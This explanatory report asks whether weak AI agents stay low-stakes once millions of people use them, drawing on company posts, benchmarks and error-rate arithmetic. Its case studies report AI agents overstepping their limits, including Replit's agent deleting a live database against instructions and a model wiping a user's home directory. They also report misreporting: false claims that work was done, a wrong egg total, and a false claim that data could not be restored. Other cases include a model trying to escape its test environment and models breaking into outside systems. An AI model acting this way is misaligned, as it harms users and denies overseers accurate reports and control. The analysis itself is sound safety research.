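# Whether weak AI agents are low-stakes at deployment scale

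## What is the claim that weak agents are low-stakes?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses software tools to take actions, such as clicking, typing, sending messages, buying things and editing files. A chatbot only answers in text. If a chatbot gets a bank account number wrong, a person still has to enter it on the bank's website and may notice the mistake before sending the money. An agent with access to the account can make the same mistake and send the money without anyone checking the number.

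Agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would, work in a loop. The software around the model takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model outputs a next step, such as a click at specific pixel coordinates. The software carries out that step, takes a new screenshot, and repeats the process until the model signals that the task is finished. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes roughly this method in *Developing a computer use model*, a post that accompanied its release of such an agent in October 2024.

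AI companies have argued that the public should get agents early, while the models inside them are still weak, because mistakes then do little harm and people can learn a lot from them. This early-release argument assumes that a weak model means low stakes. A model is weak here if evaluators judge that it lacks the skill to cause catastrophic harm or give serious help with it. Catastrophic harm is harm on the scale that company safety frameworks and frontier AI laws single out, such as mass deaths or more than a billion dollars of damage in one incident. The stakes are how much can be lost, which depends on whether one counts per action, per user or across the whole deployment. A model's reach is the number of people, accounts and products it touches, and it can be enormous even when the model is weak.

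### The argument for early release

The agent that Anthropic released in 2024 was weak. It ran on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday desktop computer tasks on which people generally score 70–75%. The next-best model of its kind scored 7.7%. Anthropic called the agent slow and often error-prone but still released it as a public beta.

Anthropic based its reasoning on its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which assigns models to AI Safety Levels and matches the safeguards they need to the catastrophic risk they present. The company's existing safeguards are enough for Level 2, while Levels 3 and 4 are for models that present catastrophic risks. Anthropic checked whether the ability to operate a computer moved the model to a higher level and found that it did not. It judged it "likely better to introduce computer use now"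 than to add it for the first time to a far more dangerous model, because the company could then start working on the safety problems "before the stakes are too high".

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from its view of how AI progresses. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it once expected a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. Caution about every early system made sense on that view, and OpenAI at first held back its 2019 model GPT-2. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, each offering the best available lessons for the next. It therefore follows a policy it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, watches what happens, fixes problems and releases again. OpenAI writes, "As AI becomes more powerful, the stakes grow higher", so it wants to learn from early systems while the stakes are lower.

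Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the TED conference on 11 April 2025 that the way to learn to build safe systems is to deploy them to the world, "Getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low", according to the transcript published by The Singju Post. It would be unfair to quote him as saying that agents are low-stakes, because his next sentence was about the new category of problems that agents would bring. A few minutes later, he said of agents with access to a person's systems and information that "when the AI makes a mistake, it's much higher stakes". He also gave a commercial reason for care, saying that nobody will use an agent that might empty their bank account. In the same conversation he put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so "relatively low" can hardly have referred to the number of users.

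Put in steps, the early-release argument looks like this:

1. AI agents are coming, and the models inside them will keep getting more able.
2. Some of their safety problems only come to light in real use.
3. The present model is weak: it cannot cause a catastrophe.
4. Therefore its mistakes are cheap.
5. So finding the problems now costs less than finding them later, with a stronger model.
6. So companies should release agents now.

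This report tests step 4. Evaluators can check step 3 by examining the model, but to check step 4 they would have to know who uses the agent, what it can access, how often it acts and how quickly anyone notices a fault, none of which they can learn by testing the model alone.

Neither company put step 4 in those words. Anthropic's claim was comparative, since saying that stakes would be "too high" later implies only that they are lower now. A defender can add that the company meant catastrophic stakes throughout. Anthropic also wrote that its "chief concerns with computer use focus on present-day harms rather than future ones", reasoning that computer use mostly lowers the barrier to applying skills the model already has. The company evidently did not think mistakes were harmless, since its post warns about prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads), tells beta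 users to take precautions, and describes monitoring for election misuse in the weeks before the US vote.

Step 4 is worth testing even though the comparative version can do without it, because the comparative version doesn't establish how much harm weak agents do now. That harm could be smaller than it would be later and still be large, and a company deciding whether to go from a thousand testers to ten million users needs to know its size. Anthropic's own reassurance about elections rested on the judgment that computer use was neither advanced enough nor able to run at a large enough scale to raise the risk above that of existing tools. Either ability or scale could change without the other.

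### A definition with three parts

Alignment research, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, gives "low-stakes" a more exact meaning. Paul Christiano (2021), in *low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only average behavior matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system starts to misbehave, its developers keep training it on what it actually did, and its behavior changes before anything irreversible happens. Christiano wanted to isolate a tractable part of the alignment problem, not to judge products, but his definition fits the early-release argument closely because both depend on correcting faults faster than those faults do damage.

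The formal version has three quantities. Suppose a system makes *T* decisions, one after another.

- ρ (rho) is a bound on how much a single decision can matter: the largest gap in value between one possible output and another, assuming that everything afterwards goes right.
- *k* is the delay before correction. Developers can train on everything that happened up to decision *t* in time for decision *t* + *k*.
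- *T* is the number of decisions overall.

The goal is to keep the system's total shortfall, compared with a model that always does what people want, within the order of ρ*k*√*T*. The square root favors early release because when the number of decisions, *T*, quadruples, the bound on the total shortfall only doubles, and the bound on the average shortfall per decision halves. If the system meets this goal, is constantly retrained, and runs for long enough, its average shortfall becomes small despite its early mistakes.

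But the bound is meaningful only if ρ*k*, the most damage the system can do before retraining catches up, is small compared with everything at stake. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this type for convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, but neural networks don't have convex losses. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them, though his argument is informal. He also assumes a good objective, which means that whoever does the retraining can tell good outputs from bad ones, because retraining won't fix a fault that nobody recognizes.

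The stakes of deploying an agent depend on the loss per decision, the number of decisions, and how long a fault lasts before somebody corrects it. A model's ability slightly affects all three but determines none of them.

Ability limits the largest loss an agent can cause in a single decision. A model that cannot help build a weapon cannot cause a loss on that scale in one action, and a finding of Level 2 is informative about whether a model has that ability. Below that ceiling, how much damage an action can do depends mostly on what the agent has permission to touch. In an incident Anthropic recounted as an amusing story, Claude accidentally clicked to stop a long screen recording while the company was recording demonstrations for the 2024 launch, and all the footage was lost. The model failed 85% of its test tasks but could still destroy the recording with a single click, and the loss was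 small because the file was a demo.

Less capable models also don't reliably stay within their bounds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for that model, reports the results of a test OpenAI built to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what its user authorized. The older and less capable GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. One comparison between two models from one company does not establish a trend, and the safeguards would presumably have stopped some of those actions, but the result shows that the weaker of two models is not necessarily the safer one to trust with a password.

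The number of decisions depends on price, marketing, default settings and whether the agent waits for a request or starts work unprompted. A model's test scores affect this number only indirectly, because people stop using tools that do not work.

Defenders of early release have their strongest argument on the time until correction, because a bad agent often fails visibly. When an agent leaves a coding demo to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park, as Claude also did in 2024, people notice quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that weaker models failed consistently across repeated runs of 52 office tasks in web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. This supports the argument, since a developer can find a repeatable failure before launch. But in the errors that remain, the same testers found that models lost most of their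 points by misreading the page, and usually reported the work as done anyway. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet that looks finished can go unnoticed for months, so the delay *k* for such errors depends on whether a person happens to check.

Christiano saw that low stakes per decision need not mean low stakes overall. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that every big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still do great harm there if people did not understand what it was doing, because things could get worse a little at a time. A later reader of his post argued that existing techniques are now good enough to "declare victory" on the low-stakes version of alignment. If that is right, developers know how to train a well-behaved system when the stakes are low, but this doesn't show that any particular deployment is low-stakes.

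### What has changed since 2024

Agents now score above the human range on OSWorld. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4%, compared with a score of 14.9% two years earlier. The same model scores 75.7% on a stricter version of the test, which checks more than 2,800 intermediate goals as well as the final result. On office tasks set by Artificial Analysis, the best agents scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes.

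Until recently, agents did much worse on long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests them on 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim from messy receipts while new emails keep changing the facts. Each task needs around 300 steps, compared with about 30 in the original OSWorld. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 83.5% on a cleaned-up version of the old test but fully completed only 20.6% of the new tasks, or 54.8% with partial credit. The agents had little trouble clicking and typing, but they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived halfway through, and guessed when they could have asked the user. They also spent under 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors, which is directly relevant to the time until correction.

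OpenAI has since reported scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark. These figures probably count partial credit, since GPT-5.5 had plateaued near 13% under all-or-nothing scoring. If so, they should be compared with the earlier partial-credit score of 54.8%. Either way, this is large progress within a few months.

Agents' reach has grown even more than their ability. In 2024, the people using Anthropic's agent were developers trying a beta. On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that browses the web, sends email and books travel. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that the company's chief executive told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent, and a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common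 use, with an average purchase of over $200. Demand exceeded Meta's expectations by so much that in the first week the company had to ask Stripe, its payment processor, to raise credit limits.

Fewer people use Muse than have set up accounts. *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, in The Information, cites internal data from some weeks after the launch showing that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. These lower figures are the better guide to how many decisions the agent makes, but they are still in the millions, and Meta plans to reach many more people. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, a Ukrainian news report on the same call, quotes Zuckerberg as saying that the company is building capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years.

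OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, arrived in the same month as Muse, at first for subscribers paying $100 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company opened them to its $20 plan and to Europe on 2 December 2026. The article gives no number of users, so the lower price is the best hint of their reach. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that Dots are on by default for Enterprise customers and look for ways to help before the user asks. In one example, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. That approval is the kind of human check a chatbot user gets automatically. OpenAI also spent two months refining Dots with its keenest subscribers before widening access, which matches the company's description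 of iterative deployment.

Christiano's delay *k* counts decisions rather than days, so it grows with the number of users. Suppose a developer takes a week to notice and fix a fault in an agent. With 1,000 testers each giving the agent one task a day, *k* is 7,000. With 2.5 million daily users, a quarter of Muse's 10 million, *k* is 17.5 million, or 2,500 times larger, even though the model and the response time are the same. If a task can lose at most $200, about the size of an average Muse purchase, the maximum loss ρ*k* rises from $1.4 million to $3.5 billion. No real fault would reach that maximum, which assumes that every task loses the full $200. But to keep the maximum at its beta level, the company would have to correct faults 2,500 times faster, in about four minutes.

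### Weak compared with what?

What counts as a weak agent changes over time. In October 2024, the best OSWorld score for a model working from the screen was 14.9%. Two years later, Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of small models, lost no points to browser actions in an office test run by Artificial Analysis. By 2024 standards, it would have been an extraordinary model. A model can also look superhuman on one test and, in the same month, fall short of a competent colleague on another. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two strongest, on its own real work tasks, and that none met the standard it sets for employees.

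The early-release argument is still relevant even though the weak models it was about are gone, because the strongest model is often not the one doing the work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offers Astra for the hardest projects and Sol as the "go-to model for everyday work". Forlini reports that since November 2026 OpenAI has also routed Dots' tasks to models that use less computing power than GPT-6 Astra, and on the more challenging everyday tasks GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much. These models are very capable, and a lower price does not imply that a model is weak in the sense of the safety frameworks. But a company that wants to call its product too limited to be dangerous will look to smaller models.

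They also end up with the most users. The head of ChatGPT's consumer business had said a month earlier that taking Dots to the masses would need a breakthrough in computing efficiency, and the $20 subscribers got access after OpenAI announced one. Meta, according to Osmonbekov, intends to keep Muse free except for people who want heavier use or more advanced models. Under pricing like that, the largest group of users gets the less advanced model, so the less capable model makes the most decisions.

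## How do rare errors add up across millions of users?

When an agent handles millions of tasks a day, even a very low failure rate (the share of tasks in which a given kind of harm occurs) means that failures happen all the time. To estimate what they cost, multiply three numbers:

expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × average loss per failure

An agent with 10 million users who each give it three tasks a day handles 30 million tasks daily. If one task in 10,000 goes wrong and costs somebody $50, the agent makes 3,000 costly errors a day, which add up to $150,000 a day, or about $55 million a year. This total is the aggregate harm, which covers everyone the deployment harms, including people who never chose to use the agent. It averages about $5.50 a year per user, or half a cent per task. Even if each user could reasonably ignore a risk that small, the company running the agent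 would have to take the total seriously.

All these numbers are invented, and the answer is most sensitive to the $50, because a few very large losses can raise an average a lot. Suppose that one task in 10 million also costs $100,000, perhaps because the agent sends a house deposit to the wrong account. This happens three times a day and costs $300,000, twice as much as the 3,000 small errors put together. The same agent could have errors of several sizes:

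| Loss per error | How often | Number of errors | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 3,000 a day | $150,000 |
| $5,000 | 1 in 1 million tasks | 30 a day | $150,000 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 10 million tasks | 3 a day | $300,000 |
| $10 million | 1 in 1 billion tasks | about 11 a year | $300,000 |

Somebody who checked 100,000 tasks would see about ten of the $50 errors and probably none of the other three kinds. They would estimate the harm at $150,000 a day, but an agent with all four kinds of error causes $900,000 of harm a day.

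For the worst errors, people may care less about the average than about whether one happens at all. If each task has a probability *p* of a severe failure, the chance of at least one in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 1,000 beta testers each give the agent one task a day for a year, the chance that they see the $10 million error in the last row is about 0.04%. If the same agent handles 30 million tasks a day, the chance of that error is 3% on the first day, 59% within a month and over 99.99% within a year.

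This second formula assumes that tasks fail independently. When one fault hits many users at once, the expected total stays the same, but the failures cluster into fewer, worse days.

### What tests can rule out

Companies test models before release, but a model can pass every test and still have a surprisingly high failure rate. By the statistical rule of three, after *n* runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This limit is the failure rate *p* that would produce *n* clean runs in a row only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

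An agent can pass 3,000 test runs without a failure and still have a failure rate of 0.1%. For an imaginary agent whose users produce 30 million runs a day, that rate means 30,000 failures a day. Testers would need 30,000 clean runs to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, and 30 million to rule out one in 10 million. They would then have to check as many runs as the agent's users produce in a day.

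Published safety tests cover far fewer interactions than the imaginary agent would handle in a day. Anthropic (2026) tested its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, on 300 harmful requests about elections, and the model handled all of them safely. By the rule of three, it could still mishandle up to 1% of such requests. The company also tested the model on 112 harmful computer tasks, and reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions with a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for misleading behavior. Even if a test found no failures in 4,100 sessions, the same rule would allow up to about 22,000 failures a day at the imaginary agent's scale.

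Results from such tests are also hard to turn into a rate for ordinary use, because testers pick prompts that are likely to cause trouble. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its most challenging prompts do not represent average traffic. Error rates in these tests are probably higher than in everyday use, but nobody can tell by how much from the tests alone.

Small tests are good at catching common faults. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, screens changes to its customer-service agents by simulating 100 customer interactions at a time. Each batch takes less than ten minutes, and the method has caught failed tool calls and a server setup that lacked the component for reading tool calls. But a clean batch of 100 only rules out failure rates above about 3%. The simulation also replaces every tool that could change something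 with a stand-in that returns made-up answers, so it can't show what happens after an agent changes a real account. Nubank follows the simulation with evaluation on live customers.

### Forecasting failures from real conversations

OpenAI has developed a larger test that uses ordinary conversations, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply. A second AI model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model. Researchers also look through the replies for new kinds of misbehavior. After release, they run the same checks on real traffic to measure the forecast's accuracy.

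The forecasts are accurate enough to be useful. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across about 1.3 million conversations with four models, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. When the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's older tests built from difficult prompts. In one success, Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent the results of its tools in 198 of every 100,000 replies, up from 65 for the previous model, and the actual rate was 207.

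Some forecasts were far off. OpenAI's models sometimes use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts for that model scored no better on average than assuming it would behave like the previous model. They did better where behavior changed a lot, which is where a company most needs a warning. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers can reduce.

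OpenAI has since used the method for a real release. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of only 1.2, but for the easier problem of replaying an old model on its own conversations. The company could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

Even a perfect simulation of this size would miss the rarest failures. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If one message counts as one task, a failure just below that limit would happen up to 150 times a day for the imaginary agent. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The $100,000 error in the table is this rare, and it would happen three times a day. OpenAI therefore still uses red-teaming, in which testers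 deliberately try to make a model fail. Red-teaming can reveal that a severe failure is possible, but it doesn't measure the failure rate used in the formula.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions change things. Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms that researchers want to forecast. They instead had a second model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, and tried this on about 120,000 runs of coding agents used by OpenAI's staff. When another model was asked to pick the real run from a pair, it at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, after the researchers gave the simulator extra material, including the original code and records of past tool calls. Coding may be a favorable case, though, because engineers can restore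 an old copy of the code but can't restore an online shop's past prices and stock.

Defenders of early release can fairly cite this evidence, because if tests miss rare failures, only real use will find them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. It says the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

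I think this is good evidence for small releases, but it says less about large ones.

A handful of employees found these failures. A company can find rarer ones through a wider release, but only by letting them happen. If it needs to see a failure ten times before it notices the pattern, learning about a $50 error costs $500 and learning about a $100,000 error costs $1 million, plus the cost of any further errors while engineers work on a fix.

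### Error rates that companies have measured

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports a count of everyday mistakes by Operator, a web-browsing agent released to a limited group in January 2025. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order.

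OpenAI then trained Operator to ask for confirmation before it finalized actions such as purchases, and estimated that this cut the risk by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have. If the cut applied equally to the five worst errors, their rate would fall from 5% to 0.5%. At 30 million tasks a day, that would still be 150,000 errors a day. This figure is rough, because with a sample of 100 the original rate could be anywhere between about 2% and 11%. The sample is also too small to tell us much about the worst losses. It didn't include OpenAI's own example of a severe mistake, sending a large sum to the wrong party, but by the rule of three that mistake could still happen in up to 3% of tasks. OpenAI set Operator to refuse all banking transactions, and it did so in 94% of test cases.

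Operator was a weak model by the standards of OpenAI's safety framework, scoring "Low" for autonomy and for help with biological and similar weapons. It scored low partly because it misread long, random-looking strings, such as DNA sequences. This weakness makes an agent less useful for designing a virus but more likely to get an account number wrong.

Most of Operator's mistakes probably cost little. In February 2025, a writer in the NZ Herald described asking it to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen without asking, for about $31 including delivery, fees and a tip, and then reported the total as $19.68.

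After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues used an AI model to check about 700,000 real ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT falsely claimed to have finished a task or answered a question in 259 of every 100,000 replies. At 30 million replies a day, that would be about 78,000 false claims a day. Many of these claims may have done users no harm, but they make failures harder to notice.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended in coding tasks, though still rarely. After the release, The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported that the model had deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases. Running with full access to the computer and no protective barrier, it tried to change a setting for temporary files and wiped the user's home directory. OpenAI called this extremely rare, but the loss was severe for anyone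 without a backup, so it is a real example of the rare errors lower down the table.

OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that milder flags were almost exactly as common in both models. If rare severe errors account for most of the harm, the drop in serious flags matters more than the lack of change in milder ones. But a failure that never appeared in the 54,000 simulated tasks could still happen about 1,700 times a day at the imaginary agent's scale.

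### Large numbers from tiny shares

Even a tiny share of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. About 0.15%, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI called conversations that raise such concerns "extremely rare", which is true as a share of all conversations. At that rate, a beta with 1,000 users would include only one or two people a week with signs of suicidal planning, too few to learn much about how the model treats them.

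These figures count people in crisis, not bad replies. Many of these people would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, and talking to it may have helped some of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and made replies that fall short of its standards 65–80% less common. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of acceptable replies in tests rose from 77% to 91% for prompts about suicide and from 27% to 92% for prompts about psychosis. Hundreds of millions of people had therefore already been using a model that failed most of OpenAI's psychosis tests.

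Applying the remaining 9% failure rate to 1.2 million people would be wrong, because test prompts need not resemble real conversations. In real traffic, Williams and colleagues found that, per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7, reinforced delusional or similar beliefs in 5.2, and encouraged unhealthy emotional dependence in 32.1. They had forecast that the rate for emotional dependence would fall slightly, from the previous model's 12.6 to 10.6, but it more than doubled.

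Many incidents do not always mean a lot of harm. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models had done something problematic, such as bypassing a restriction. Some happened in the real world and others in testing, including tests meant to provoke misbehavior. The count included failed attempts, and most incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. Much of the total comes from the number of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs where it could not solve the task any other way. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 incidents.

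Severe failures can be very hard to find among millions of transcripts. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from testing and internal work for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and the company found four incidents, involving seven runs. Its checks before release had not shown signs of misbehavior this severe. These were strong models doing security exercises, so the numbers are a poor guide to how often a shopping agent fails.

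### Compared with what people would have done

People also send emails to the wrong person and buy the wrong thing, so judging whether an agent makes matters worse requires subtracting the harm that would have happened without it. If people would make 6,000 errors a day on the same 30 million tasks, and each error costs $50, the imaginary agent prevents $150,000 of harm a day by making only 3,000.

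The benefits also grow with the number of users. If the agent saves one minute per task and the user's time is worth $12 an hour, each task brings a benefit of 20 cents, compared with an expected loss of half a cent. Across 30 million tasks a day, the benefit is $6 million, far more than the $900,000 that all four kinds of error in the table would cost together. Adding users multiplies the benefits and losses equally, so the ratio between them stays the same. A deployment can therefore do a great deal of harm in total and still be worthwhile.

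This is a strong reply, but it depends on an average. Users save minutes, while a few people bear the severe losses, and some of those people never chose to use the agent. The minutes other people save don't compensate someone who loses a house deposit. The reply also depends on a reliable estimate of the severe losses, the number companies find hardest to measure.

Little data exists for comparing agents' errors with people's. The Operator system card gives no human error rate for its 100 prompts, and OpenAI compares GPT-6 Astra with its earlier models. The desktop test OSWorld has a human score, but it measures how many tasks people finish, not how much damage they do when they fail. A company could give people and an agent the same tasks and accounts, then count the losses each causes. It would need about 9,400 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a serious-error rate of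 0.5% from one of 0.25%. Comparing errors that occur once in a million tasks would take millions of tasks.

The right comparison also depends on what the user would otherwise have done. For a bill that someone has to pay anyway, the comparison is with how often people make mistakes when paying bills. A person in crisis might otherwise have called a helpline, talked to a friend, or talked to no one, and OpenAI's estimates don't show which. When an agent does something that nobody would have done without it, there are no human errors to subtract. The writer who asked Operator about eggs only wanted to know where they were cheap, and would not have spent $31 on a dozen without the agent.

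## What can go wrong when agents act in real accounts and spend real money?

The harm an agent's mistake can do depends mostly on what the agent has access to, while the model's ability affects how often it makes mistakes. Operator could buy the writer's eggs only because it had access to a shopping account. Without one, the same misunderstanding would have produced only some unwanted text. When a user logs an agent in to a website, the website usually treats the agent's clicks as the user's own. The agent can then do nearly everything the user can, such as read old messages, change a delivery address or empty a savings account.

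The same mistake can do more harm when an agent has more permissions. Suppose a user asks whether this month's rent has gone out, and the agent mistakes a scheduled payment for a missed one. If the agent can only view the account, it gives a wrong answer. If it can also make payments, it may pay the rent twice, and if it can send email too, it may mistakenly apologize to the landlord for paying late.

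In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the database. Lemkin tried anyway and got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company would separate the databases its agent works on from live ones. The agent's false report could have done more damage than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data.

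*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) traces deleted databases to tools that let agents take irreversible actions (ones that nobody can undo with reasonable effort or expense). An agent with read-only access to Lemkin's database might have described it wrongly, but it could not have deleted the records.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy size 9 running shoes for less than $100. The agent has to log in, choose a pair and pay, and the user may have to dispute the result.

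An agent's access to an account depends on how it logs in. If the user shares a password, the agent can use the whole account. Many websites also support OAuth, a standard protocol in which the user approves access once and the agent's software receives a token that proves it has permission. A token can grant less access than a password, such as permission to view orders but not place them. It can also remain valid after the task ends. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel points out that a token approved weeks ago may still permit checkout today, even if the user has now asked the agent only to search. If the agent tries to buy something anyway, the shop will accept the valid token and complete the sale.

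Next, the agent compares shoes and puts a pair in the cart. It may pick a men's 9 when the user wanted a women's 9, overlook the shipping charge, or choose a seller that doesn't accept returns. Correcting these errors costs nothing before checkout, so the best time to catch them is just before the agent pays. But the user has to see the actual cart, because a summary based on the same misreading will look correct. Operator also understated the total when it reported buying the eggs.

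When the agent pays by card, the card issuer checks that the card is valid, that the customer has enough credit, and that the purchase doesn't look like fraud. The issuer never sees the instruction about size 9. Fraud checks are meant to detect someone other than the customer using the card, but an agent ordering from the customer's usual shop, perhaps on the customer's own computer, looks a lot like the customer. After payment, the shop can often still cancel the order before it ships. An instant bank transfer or a cryptocurrency payment usually leaves no time to cancel.

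If an agent buys the wrong shoes, the user can return them or dispute the charge. Luitel gives an example of why a dispute may be hard to settle. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

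If an agent picks the wrong shoes, the user can remove them from the cart for free, cancel the order by email before they ship, or return them after they arrive, perhaps paying the postage. The user loses the full price if the seller refuses returns and the agent's payment can't be reversed.

### How much agents can touch

Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, measured what kinds of access developers give to agents. The study collected 177,436 tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 on 19,388 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the most common open standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, such as a calendar. Reasoning tools analyze data. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by sending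 cryptocurrency. People who also sorted samples of the tools agreed with the model 81% of the time.

Action tools made up only 36% of the collection, but their share of developers' downloads rose from 27% to 65% in 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools published by registered companies. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These tools raise the stakes because an agent with a browser can reach any account its user is logged in to, while a tool for reading one calendar is limited to that calendar.

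Download counts measure usage only roughly. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download counts, and a download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent used it. The study also credits each download to every tool on the server, so a server with one tool for reading files and nine for editing them counts mostly as action even if its users only read. Software development accounted for about 90% of downloads, so the trend reflects programmers' agents more than shopping assistants like Muse.

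Most action tools supported medium-stakes jobs such as systems administration. Stein rated each job's stakes using a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. These ratings apply to the whole job, but a tool may do only a small part of it. The medical tools in the collection, for example, could process images but couldn't authorize prescriptions. Finance was an exception, with more action tools than the overall pattern predicted for such high-stakes jobs.

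The number of servers with a payment tool rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold increase roughly matched the growth in agent tools of all kinds, which was about 36-fold over the same period. Stein also found a trend toward tools for paying directly in cryptocurrency, where regulators worry about weaker oversight and fewer ways to reverse a transaction.

### How often an action is final

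Defenders of early release have good evidence that most of what agents do is harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and used Claude to classify them. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and in 73% a person appeared to be involved in some way. These results don't conflict with Stein's, because people can usually undo an action such as editing a file.

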